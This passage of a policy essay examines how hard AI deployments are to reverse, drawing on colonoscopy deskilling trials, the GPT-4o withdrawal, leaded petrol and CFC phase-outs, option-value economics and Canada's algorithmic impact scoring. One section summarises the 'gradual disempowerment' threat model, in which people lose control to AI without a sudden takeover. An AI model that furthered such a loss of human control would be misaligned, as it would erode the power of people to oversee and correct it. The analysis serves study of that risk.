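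A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rough substitute for the adenoma rate.

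| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial was too small to exclude a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

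The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors' unassisted work declined while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian trial measured what happened after AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone. If so, it would count as an interim loss in a reversibility rating. A hospital that switched off a faulty tool might miss more adenomas for a time and then recover.

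All the doctors in these two studies had learned to do colonoscopies without AI, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 beforehand. The results therefore provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start and have no earlier skill to regain. There is even less evidence from the rest of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills in only one study, the Polish one.

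### A model that users wanted back

Users' attachment can limit a maker's choices even if nobody has lost a skill. Few people missed the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. But on 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, where it had been available for over a year. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around it and others because they felt they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman said that paying users could keep GPT-4o, and it was back within days.

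OpenAI had the same technical control in August as in April, and a newer model ready to replace GPT-4o. It could have refused the protesters' demands, so yielding was a commercial decision rather than a case of real irreversibility. The protest still delayed the withdrawal by six months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The withdrawal had become easier mainly because users had gradually moved to newer models over those months.

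A company that needed to withdraw a model urgently for safety reasons would not have six months, and it would face the same protests from people who had noticed nothing wrong.

### Gradual disempowerment

GPT-4o was a single company's product, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a similar concern about whole societies. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, along with some of the influence they have through voting and through what they buy. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them content, but this reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from automated companies.

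Losses in one area can worsen losses in another, since economic power affects both politics and culture. The conference version of the paper, *Position* (2025), concludes that the result could be an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", even though no single step was irreversible.

Whether a public agency can go back to human decisions after handing them to an AI system depends on how many other agencies have done the same. An assessor who looks at one agency at a time will miss this. Suppose ten agencies each employ 100 caseworkers. The first hands its decisions to an AI system and keeps 20 caseworkers. If the system fails, the other nine agencies can lend it the missing 80, or about nine people each. The other agencies then adopt the system and make the same cuts, one by one, each reasoning that the first agency's move was safe. If a fault affects the system all ten now use,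 they need 1,000 caseworkers and have only 200.

The shortage in that example would take years to fix, but it need not be permanent, because the agencies could still hire and train people. For the loss to be permanent, the public would also have to lose the power to insist that they do so. This part of the argument is more speculative. It assumes that governments and companies would stop responding to the public, and that the public could do nothing about it.

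*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI and people who don't challenge the systems that displace them. People often do challenge new technology, and a forecast that leaves this out is incomplete. Still, the protest over GPT-4o is a reason to be cautious about relying on public resistance, because the users were demanding to keep the system. Resistance is also likely to be weakest where a system works well most of the time.

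Studies of individual users cannot settle how reliance on AI affects the ability to change course. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real use of chatbots, describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it examines. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If so, many people may still have the skills to take over from AI systems for a time.

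Reliance on AI could plausibly reduce people's ability to change course, but nobody has yet shown that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly accepts that delegation can erode the knowledge and capacity people need to manage without AI, but does not treat this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise and rehearsed procedures for switching over would all make it easier to stop relying on AI.

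### How leaded petrol and CFCs were withdrawn

It is somewhat encouraging that governments have removed technologies that were in use almost everywhere, including leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Fuel companies added lead to make engines run smoothly. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and the gases damaged the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

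| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | About 1930 |
| Early warning | Deaths of workers making the additive, 1924 | Research on the ozone layer, 1974 |
| Main limits begin | 1970s, in the United States and elsewhere | Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987 |
| End | 2021, when Algeria stopped selling it for cars | 1996 for most production in rich countries, 2010 in developing ones |

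The CFC case fits Collingridge's dilemma well, because nobody in 1930 knew about the danger to the ozone layer. The lead case fits less well, because doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and some warned against the additive in the 1920s, when it would have been fairly easy to stop. Organised interests and the experts allied with them were a larger obstacle than ignorance.

Both withdrawals were possible largely because substitutes left most of the surrounding system in place. Drivers kept their roads and filling stations, and households could still buy refrigerators. A complementary technology, the catalytic converter, also helped end the reliance on lead. From the mid-1970s most new American cars had converters to clean their exhaust, and because lead ruins them, car makers needed unleaded petrol to be on sale.

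Coordination also helped in phasing out CFCs. Like a hospital leaving record system A by itself, a manufacturer that gave up CFCs alone would have been at a disadvantage, because it risked losing customers to cheaper rivals. The Montreal Protocol set a common timetable for the whole industry, with more time for developing countries, and soon added a fund to help them pay for the change. The timetable was easier to enforce because relatively few companies made CFCs.

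Even so, these withdrawals were slow. Most CFC production ended 36 years after the 1974 warning, and leaded petrol ended nearly a century after the first deaths. The withdrawals also did not repair all the damage. UN scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066, and many adults still live with the effects of the lead they breathed as children.

AI would probably not be as easy to withdraw. A refrigerator needs a gas with certain physical properties, so chemists could look for another gas that had them. A general AI system may do hundreds of different tasks for one organisation, and each would need its own substitute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which tests Collingridge's dilemma against past cases, finds that risks have been harder to manage when they come from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities, or depend heavily on how people respond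 to an innovation. Both conditions seem to apply to AI.

AI may also differ from lead and CFCs in who depends on it. The officials who negotiated the Montreal Protocol did not need CFCs to read the evidence, draft the treaty or check that countries obeyed it. If regulators come to rely on AI systems for such work, they will need the technology in order to decide whether to restrict it. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is most worrying on this point, and the history of lead and CFCs is weak evidence against it.

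### Why a reversibility rating needs a date

A rating made at launch describes a technology that almost nobody relies on yet. Suppose a welfare agency moves its claims to an AI system and keeps its 40 caseworkers as a fallback. It would need 25 of them to process urgent claims by hand if the system failed, so an assessor rates the change as reversible. The agency does not replace caseworkers who leave, and 15% leave each year. The number left after $t$ years is

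$$40 \times 0.85^t$$

which gives 34 after one year, about 29 after two and fewer than 25 after three. By then the rating is wrong, and it may go wrong sooner if the remaining caseworkers are out of practice.

An assessor who knows these figures can put an expiry date on the rating. In this case, the agency should have the rating renewed before the end of the third year or hire replacements. When use grows unpredictably, the rating should also need renewal if the system's share of decisions passes a set level, the number of trained staff falls below a set minimum, or another important system begins to depend on the system. Canada's federal government already requires scheduled reviews of its automated decision systems.

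Reassessment should continue after a technology is well established. Collingridge wanted people to monitor entrenched technologies as well as new ones, as Genus and Stirling stress, and to be ready to reverse even deep commitments. By then, an honest reassessment may conclude that the technology has become irreversible in practice. Because the owner will not want to hear this, the assessor should not depend on the owner for work.

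Any hospital could test its fallback directly by working without AI on a few days a month, much as the Polish centres did on some days as part of a trial. Its doctors would stay practised at working unaided, and the hospital would have a recent measurement of how well they do it. Some patients would be worse off without the AI on those days, so the hospital should choose work in which a missed finding is likely to be caught in time.

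## Whether irreversibility justifies a stricter tier

If technologies become harder to withdraw as people come to rely on them, it may make sense to be strict with some of them before anyone has shown that they do harm. The usual argument is that people will know more later about how harmful a technology is, and an irreversible step taken now would stop them from acting on what they learn. So if two steps have the same expected harms and benefits, the irreversible one should have to meet a stricter standard.

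Economists worked this argument out in 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between preserving and developing a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Its example, as Sunstein describes it, is a redwood forest that could be kept open to visitors or logged. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a planned ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

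### Deploying now or waiting a year

Suppose a health service is deciding whether an AI system should replace the nurses on its telephone advice line. The system would bring a net benefit of £10 million in its first year. There is a 70% chance that the system is good and would bring a further benefit of £40 million after that, and a 30% chance that it is bad and would cause a loss of £60 million, mostly by telling seriously ill callers to stay at home. A neighbouring country already uses the system and will publish a thorough study of it in a year.

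If the health service deploys now and cannot go back, the expected value in £ million is

$$10 + 0.7 \times 40 - 0.3 \times 60 = 20$$

If it waits for the study, it gives up the first £10 million but deploys only if the system is good, which is worth £28 million ($0.7 \times 40$). If it deploys now and can withdraw the system at no cost when the study is unfavourable, it gets the early benefit and still avoids keeping a bad system, which is worth £38 million ($10 + 28$).

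| Choice | Expected value (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 20 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 28 |
| Deploy now, withdraw free of charge if the study is unfavourable | 38 |
| Wait, but the study never appears | 10 |

The irreversible deployment would pass a conventional cost-benefit analysis because its value, £20 million, is positive. Approving it would still be a mistake, because waiting is worth £8 million more.

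In the last row, the neighbouring country cancels the study, so the health service will face the same odds in a year as it does today. Deploying then is worth $0.7 \times 40 - 0.3 \times 60 = 10$, and the service will have given up the first year's benefit and learned nothing. Without the study, irreversible deployment, worth 20, is the better choice.

### Option value

The option value of waiting is the difference between the second and fourth rows, or £18 million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If $B_2(0,\theta)$ is the later benefit without the project, $B_2(1,\theta)$ the later benefit with it, and $\theta$ whatever people do not yet know, then

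$$OV = E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

The first term is the expected result of learning before choosing, and the second is the expected result of choosing now based on today's averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher remarks that generations of analysts, himself included, have used the second term where they should have used the first.

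Keeping a choice open is valuable only if new information will arrive while there is still a choice to make. The OECD calls this value "quasi-option value" because economists have also used "option value" for something else, related to people's dislike of risk. Fisher shows that it is equivalent to a result about firms by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices before deciding, and it should count that lost chance among the costs of building.

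Option value also says how much higher the bar should be. The irreversible deployment would beat waiting only if its first-year benefit were more than £18 million, which is the 30% chance of a bad system multiplied by the £60 million loss. More generally, if $B$ is the benefit that waiting gives up, $p$ the chance that the technology is harmful and $L$ the later loss from being stuck with it, then waiting for reliable evidence is better when

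$$pL > B$$

With a 10% chance of harm, the expected loss $pL$ would be £6 million, and the health service should deploy at once even though it could never reverse the decision. With a 1% chance of a £5 billion loss, $pL$ would be £50 million, and it should wait. So irreversibility alone does not justify waiting, but a small chance of a very large irreversible loss can.

### How exit cost changes the answer

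Most technologies are neither free to withdraw nor impossible to withdraw. Suppose that withdrawing the advice system would cost $c$ million pounds, which the health service would pay only if the study were unfavourable. Deploying now would be worth

$$38 - 0.3c$$

Deploying now is worth more than the 28 from waiting as long as $c$, the loss from removing a bad system, is below about 33. If $c$ were above 60, the health service would lose less by keeping the bad system than by removing it, so the deployment would be irreversible in practice and worth 20. An investment model in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* similarly uses a single parameter for how reversible an investment is.

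Recovery infrastructure lowers the exit cost. Suppose $c$ is 45, because the health service would have to recruit and train new nurses quickly and pay for temporary cover. Deploying is then worth £24.5 million, less than waiting. For £3 million, though, the service could keep some nurses on a paid reserve and maintain the old telephone system, which would reduce $c$ to 15. Deploying would then be worth $38 - 4.5 - 3 = 30.5$, more than waiting. These preparations would therefore justify a more lenient tier for the same software.

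The £15 million estimate will go out of date, like any other part of a reversibility rating, and the exit cost that matters is the cost when the evidence becomes available.

Exit cost also leaves out the harm a system does before anyone withdraws it. Suppose an advice system, if bad, would do £15 million of irreparable harm before the study came out, and the exit cost is £20 million. Deploying is worth $38 - 0.3 \times (20 + 15) = 27.5$, slightly less than waiting. An assessor who counted only the exit cost would value deployment at 32 and wrongly choose to deploy. A technology that is easy to recall can therefore still belong in a strict tier if it does permanent harm before anyone can detect the harm.

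### Whether waiting teaches anything

The first premise, that people will learn more later, is often the weaker one. Suppose the neighbouring country's study would detect a bad system with probability $q$ and would never flag a good one as bad. Waiting is then worth $10 + 18q$, which beats irreversible deployment only if $q$ is above about 56%. Even a study that detected half of all bad systems would not justify a year's delay.

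In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months to develop shared safety protocols. Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that whether such a delay makes sense depends on how people learn about harms. Evidence may arrive over time whether or not anyone uses the technology ("lab learning"), or it may arrive only through use (learning by doing), in which case more use makes a harm more likely to show up.

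Gans models a regulator who chooses how widely people may adopt AI in each of two periods. An optimistic regulator expects, on current evidence, that the benefits will exceed the harms, and a pessimistic one expects the opposite. The table shows how the chance to learn affects adoption in the first period, compared with a world in which nobody learns.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
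|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A regulator who expects a technology to do more harm than good may still be right to allow it if it can be withdrawn later. Suppose a system brings £10 million of benefit a year, but has a 40% chance of also doing £30 million of damage a year. The expected result in the first year is a loss of £2 million. If a year of full use shows whether the system does this damage, and the regulator can then withdraw it at no cost, the expected gain in the second year is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ million pounds. The trial therefore has an expected gain of £4 million over the two years (slightly less if the regulator discounts the future). If the regulator could not withdraw the system, full deployment would have an expected loss of £2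 million each year, and the regulator should refuse it.

Lab learning works well for drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way in a test as in use. Gans thinks it works less well where a technology changes people's behaviour, because tests reveal the direct effects but miss the adjustments that follow. For the advice line, researchers in a laboratory could check the system's answers to thousands of recorded calls, but that would not show whether callers would learn to exaggerate their symptoms to get past the system to a doctor.

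Learning through use creates a further difficulty, because each user would prefer that somebody else go first. Suppose ten countries are considering the same irreversible advice system and no study is under way. If one country deploys it, the other nine learn from the result and get £28 million each, while the pioneer gets £20 million. If all ten wait, none of them learns anything and each gets £10 million. The nine could solve this by each paying the pioneer £1 million, which would leave it with £29 million and each of them with £27 million. Without such an arrangement, a rule requiring everyone to wait for evidence may prevent anyone from producing it.

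### When more learning favours commitment

Being sure to learn more later is not always a reason to commit to less now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decisions that differ only in how much information the decision-maker expects before the next one. He found, as most people would guess, that if it is right to hold back from an all-or-nothing irreversible choice when a little information is coming, it is also right when more is coming.

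A planner can turn farmland into highways but cannot turn it back. The more she expects to learn before next year's decision, the more farmland she should leave alone this year. But better information gives her a reason to hold back only if it could change that decision, which it can't if every possible finding would lead her to pave more land or every one would lead her to stop.

Epstein's other cases give less support to the argument for caution. In one, a household divides its wealth between spending now and saving, and will later learn something about the return on its investments. Money spent now is gone, so spending is the irreversible choice. The prospect of information makes saving more attractive, since the household can put its savings to better use. But it also makes the household better off in future, so it has less need to save and can spend more today. Better information leads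 to more saving if the value of extra spending to the household falls slowly, and to more spending if it falls quickly.

In another case, a firm has to order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after learning more. Better information can lead it to order more machines, even though it cannot return them, because it will want to hire many workers when the price looks good, and they will need machines. Better information reduces the order only if workers can very easily replace machines.

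The firm's machines show where the second premise can fail. Some irreversible steps help people act on what they learn. A health service that spends heavily on a system to track what happens to callers after they hang up cannot get the money back, but without the system it would learn much less from using the AI. It would be a mistake to hold such spending to a higher standard just because it is irreversible.

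*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* partly defends the case for caution. It finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, particularly whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, which fits Epstein's result for households. Most decisions about risk tiers are closer to Epstein's first case than to his later ones, since the regulator either approves a system for release or does not. The simple argument is therefore a reasonable guide to them but less reliable for decisions about how much to invest.

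### Caution can be irreversible too

Rules also have costs that nobody can recover. Kolstad (1996) analyses this in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* for pollution that builds up over time, such as greenhouse gases. Society may want to emit less today because the damage could be serious and permanent. But it may also want to spend less today on pollution-control equipment, which would be wasted if the damage turned out to be slight. The wish to keep options open can therefore support either stricter or looser controls.

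Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning about factories applies to the second effect. A company that must buy special equipment to comply with a rule is making an irreversible investment, and part of the cost is the lost value of waiting to see whether the rule is needed. Economists who have tried to measure the two effects for climate change disagree about which is larger. Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, thought nobody could say in the abstract whether irreversibility was a reason to control emissions sooner or later.

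This is a good reason for regulators to prefer rules that are cheap to repeal. Suppose a regulator wants a backup call centre for the advice line. Building one would cost £12 million, none of it recoverable, and renting one would cost £5 million a year. If there is a 30% chance that the study shows the system is bad, and the regulator rents for a year and builds only in that case, the expected cost in millions of pounds is $5 + 0.3 \times 12 = 8.6$. This is less than the £12 million cost of building immediately, and the public has a backup from the first day either way. David Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct applies to regulation as well as to technology.

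The more serious problem is that delay can itself cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient waiting for a treatment. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that existing hazards keep hurting people when regulation makes new things more expensive to try, and that AI could reduce those hazards through new medicines, safer materials and driverless cars.

The option-value calculation can handle this if the assessor counts the deaths that waiting would allow in $B$, the benefit that waiting gives up. If the advice line currently leaves many callers unanswered, and the AI system would save £25 million worth of lives and health in its first year instead of £10 million, then $B$ exceeds the £18 million option value, and the health service should deploy at once, even if it can't reverse the decision. Regulators may be tempted to count the deaths a new system causes and leave out those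 it would have prevented, because newspapers report the first kind and nobody can name the people in the second. An assessment that adds a premium for irreversible harm only when the new system causes it will be biased towards existing practice.

### Sunstein, Thierer and the case for prevention

Sunstein turns the argument into a policy he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay a premium to keep their options open while they learn. He borrows the idea from financial markets, where an investor may pay for the right to buy a share at a fixed price later without having to buy it. Sunstein discusses Judge Richard Posner's argument that making modest cuts in emissions now is like buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply later.

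Sunstein does not think that the principle always favours the environment. Cutting the use of coal may mean more nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own, and equipment for cutting emissions is a sunk cost. He concludes that the decision depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, and that for climate change the balance favours greater investment in cutting emissions. This seems right, but it means that a regulator cannot use the principle to decide what to do until somebody has estimated those losses. The principle is best seen as a reminder to include a cost that conventional analysis omits.

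Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher, favours "permissionless innovation", under which people may by default try new things without prior approval. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, published an argument for governing most AI this way, with the authorities intervening only "in a post hoc or restitutionary manner". In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, however, Thierer accepts that the case for precaution is stronger when the harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

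Thierer's argument is strong for technologies that are easy to withdraw. For the advice line, deploying with free withdrawal was worth £10 million more than waiting, and a regulator who made such systems wait for a study would waste that much each time. Many uses of AI are like this, such as software that drafts letters or sorts photographs. He is also right that precaution can do lasting damage, though he exaggerates his example when he says regulators have essentially "precautionary-principled" nuclear power out of existence. Reactors still supply nearly a tenth of the world's electricity. But some countries that gave up on reactors burned more coal or gas than they would have otherwise, and people died from the pollution.

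His exception is too narrow, however, if a harm has to meet all five conditions. A 30% chance of a bad advice system is not "highly probable", yet waiting was the right choice. If the loss is large enough, even a 1% chance can justify a delay. The condition that the harm be immediate is even harder to defend. The danger from CFCs, for example, went unnoticed for over forty years. Keeping an option open is most useful for slow harms like this, because they give a technology the most time to become entrenched.

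The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of the precautionary principle. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes it as curtailing or even disallowing innovations until their creators can prove that they will cause no theoretical harm, a test no technology could pass. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration requires far less, and Sunstein's version requires only a limited premium, so refuting the first version does not refute the other two.

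Some people go further than Sunstein and hold that where harm is irreversible, rules must prevent it rather than remedy it. Audits after an incident, fines and software updates cannot restore a dead patient, so on this view they come too late to be the main form of control. They do come too late for the victim, but that does not mean a regulator must approve everything in advance, because the prospect of paying damages can make a company careful before anything has gone wrong. Surgeons can kill people, and the law relies partly on the threat of lawsuits, as well as on licensing, to keep them careful.

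The threat of damages stops deterring a company when the harm is much larger than the company's worth. Suppose a firm worth £50 million releases a product with a 1% chance of causing £10 billion of harm. The expected harm is £100 million, but the firm can lose at most £50 million, so its own expected loss is only £500,000. It has little reason to spend more than that on safety. Compulsory insurance would help, if any insurer would offer it. The case for prevention is therefore strongest when a harm is both irreversible and too large for anyone to pay for, and much weaker when it is irreversible but small.

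### A higher bar, a staged release or a ban

Irreversibility can justify stricter requirements, a staged release or a ban, depending on how much people can learn and how they would learn it.

A higher bar is appropriate when a technology would be hard to reverse and good evidence about it is expected soon. The developer then has to wait unless it can show that the benefit of releasing the technology now is greater than the option value lost. It can also lower the bar by paying for recovery infrastructure. Because the argument for waiting depends on learning more, the regulator should name the evidence it is waiting for, say who will produce it, and set a date for the next decision. If that date passes with no new evidence and none on the way, the argument for waiting no longer holds.

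The regulator should also keep option value separate from the severity score, which may already include the harm's permanence. Option value measures what the regulator loses by deciding early, and it can be zero for a permanent harm that everyone already understands fully.

A staged release suits a technology about which people learn mainly through use. Suppose that there is no foreign study, and the health service introduces the advice system irreversibly in one region with 10% of the callers. It gets £1 million of benefit in the first year. If the system is bad, the region has an 80% chance of revealing it, which limits the later loss to £6 million instead of £60 million. The expected value is

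$$1 + 0.7 \times 40 - 0.3 \times (0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 60) \approx 24$$

This beats both full irreversible deployment (20) and waiting without a study (10). Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which many industries adopt a technology such as generative AI while society learns about its risks. The best path is gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. They also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

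A staged release works only if the first stage stays small. A gene drive released on one island may not remain there, and a developer cannot publish a model's weights to only 10% of the world. The developer can run the model on its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, which will show how ordinary users behave. It will show much less about what attackers could do by retraining the model, which is the main risk of publishing the weights. Small trials also miss harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a system.

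An option is valuable because its owner might use it, so option value can justify delaying a technology that may later be released, but cannot by itself justify a permanent ban. To justify a ban, a regulator needs to show that the expected harm exceeds the benefit and that no likely discovery would change this. Irreversibility can contribute to that case by increasing the harm, but it is not enough if the harm remains small.

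A temporary ban can last a long time when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a model would bring £10 million of benefit in its first year but could cause an irreversible loss of £60 billion. Immediate release would be worthwhile only if the chance of that loss were below 1 in 6,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need about 18,000 independent trials without a failure, and it cannot run trials in which a failure would itself cause the loss. The developer would usually do better to reduce the possible loss, for example by keeping the model on its own servers, where it can at least switch the model off.

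## How assessors score reversibility

The advice-line calculations assumed that the health service knew its exit cost in pounds and the chance that the system was bad. Officials assessing a real system seldom have either figure. They usually fill in a questionnaire with one question on reversibility, which has a few fixed answers. Each answer is worth some points, and the total determines the tier.

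Canada's federal government publishes its questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, along with completed examples, so outsiders can follow the calculation. A department must complete the questionnaire before it uses software to make or help make administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit.

### Canada's four levels

The assessment places each system in one of four impact levels, and that level determines the department's duties. The table lists the main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

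| Level | Share of maximum score | Usual impacts | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | "reversible and brief" | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | "likely reversible and short-term" | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | "difficult to reverse" and "ongoing" | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
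| IV | 76–100% | "irreversible and perpetual" | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most, because at Level III and above a human must take part in the decision. Under the 2023 text, Level I decisions "will often lead to" reversible impacts, which leaves room for exceptions. A system that makes irreversible decisions can still be placed in Level I if its total score is low enough.

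In November 2024 the Secretariat proposed a new description of each level in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Each description covered the context in which the system operates, the impacts of its decisions, and the data it uses. Reversibility became part of the main description of the impacts, from "easily reversible" at Level I to "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV. The word "easily" is an improvement because a decision can be reversible without being easy to reverse, as when a claimant can overturn a refusal only after a year of appeals.

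The draft also changed the duties that affect recovery. It dropped the requirement that departments plan for higher-level systems becoming unavailable, but it required all departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides, and to use these records to correct problems. It also required that ways to challenge a decision be "timely, effective, and easy to access". These additions would probably help someone wrongly refused a benefit more than the plan would.

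The consultation ran until 8 January 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*), and the amended directive followed on 24 June (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The amended directive's numbering differs from the draft's, so the draft is a better guide to the Secretariat's thinking than to the exact rules.

The official guidance for the questionnaire changed as well. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, online in 2024, named reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The May 2026 edition lists them among several influences on the level, alongside context and data. The newer description is closer to how the scoring works.

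### How many points reversibility is worth

The 2026 questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth a maximum of 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. A system's level depends on the share of the 169 points it receives.

The guidance gives maximum scores only for whole groups of questions, but two published assessments give one point for the answer "Reversible". If the other answers follow the four levels, "likely reversible" is worth two points, "difficult to reverse" three and "irreversible" four. Changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" would then add three points, or 1.8% of the maximum.

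A system with 84 points has 49.7% of the maximum and is in Level II. Three more points bring it to 51.5% and move it to Level III, where a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. A system with 60 points that gains three has 63, or 37%, and stays at the same level.

A three-point increase can cross a given boundary from only three starting scores. There are three boundaries, so the increase matters for nine starting scores out of more than 160. If systems were spread evenly across the range, the difference between a fully reversible harm and an irreversible one would change the level of about one system in twenty. (The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how many systems sit near a boundary.)

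Some routine technical facts add more to a system's score than the finding that its mistakes are permanent. In a published assessment of an employment insurance system, the department got four points for using data from several sources and four more for connecting the system to other IT systems. The reversibility question has probably also lost weight over time. In the 2024 edition, three points were 2.4% of the maximum score of 126.

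Good safeguards can outweigh the answer on reversibility. A further 41 questions cover mitigation, such as consultation, privacy protection and audit trails, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, can deduct 15% from its risk score. For the system with 87 points, the deduction is about 13 points, over four times the increase for irreversibility. That leaves 74 points, or 44%, and returns the system to Level II.

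The deduction is also all or nothing, and a department needs 62 mitigation points to get it. Some mitigation questions do concern recovery. In the employment insurance assessments, the department earned two points each for having a process for challenging decisions and for letting staff override the system. But a department can miss 15 mitigation points and still qualify for the deduction. If those two questions are still worth about the same, it could qualify with neither safeguard.

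### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. For the question on reversibility, that option is "reversible". A department that has never tried to correct a mistake therefore gets the same score as one that has corrected many.

A possible defence of the rule is that imposing Level III duties based on guesses would be wasteful, since departments first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when they know little about the finished system. They should complete it again before they start using the system, when they ought to know where the data comes from and who controls it. Reversibility is still hard to assess at that point because it depends on what happens to people after a mistake, and the system has not yet affected anyone.

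The rule also discourages departments from investigating, because "unknown" already gets the minimum score and an investigation can only leave the score the same or raise it. And it conflicts with the argument for safety buffers, under which uncertainty about a harm with no upper limit is a reason for a stricter tier.

A better rule would have departments calculate two totals, one with the lowest score for every unknown answer and one with the highest. Suppose a system has 82 points, including one each for reversibility and duration, and the department doesn't know the right answer to either. If both questions run from one to four points, the true total could be as high as 88. That range, 48.5% to 52.1%, crosses the boundary between Levels II and III, so the department should find out the answers or accept Level III until it does. A system with 60 points and the same two unknowns would have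 a range of 60 to 66, all in Level II, and could go ahead. Only departments whose level depended on the unknown answers would have extra work.

### How one department answered

Employment insurance is Canada's benefit for people who lose their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, such as a corrected record from an employer, staff have to recalculate what the claimant should have received. They face about 300,000 recalculations a year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department responsible trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that staff could close the claims predicted to stay unchanged.

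In the first of two published assessments, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, Employment and Social Development Canada rated the impacts as "Reversible" and brief, which scored one point each. It explained that the claims were no longer active and had no effect on current or future ones. At worst, the model would close the claim of someone who was owed more money, and that person would typically lose $300 (the median) or $900 (the average).

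This is a reason to think the harm is small, but it doesn't show that anyone would correct it. Money can fully repair a $300 underpayment, but somebody has to notice it first. A claimant who does not know that a recalculation was due has no reason to complain when the department closes the file.

The accuracy figure is not much help either. The department put the chance that a recalculation would change a benefit at around 10%, and reported that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If that means 90% of all its classifications were correct, the department could have done as well by closing every claim without reviewing any. Nor can readers tell from the figure how many underpaid people the model would miss.

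The department's later *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a similar model, have the same two answers. To explain them, the department wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on cases with a significant impact. It used the same paragraph to answer five other questions, including those about people's rights and dignity. The paragraph describes why the department wanted the model and contains nothing about correcting a mistake.

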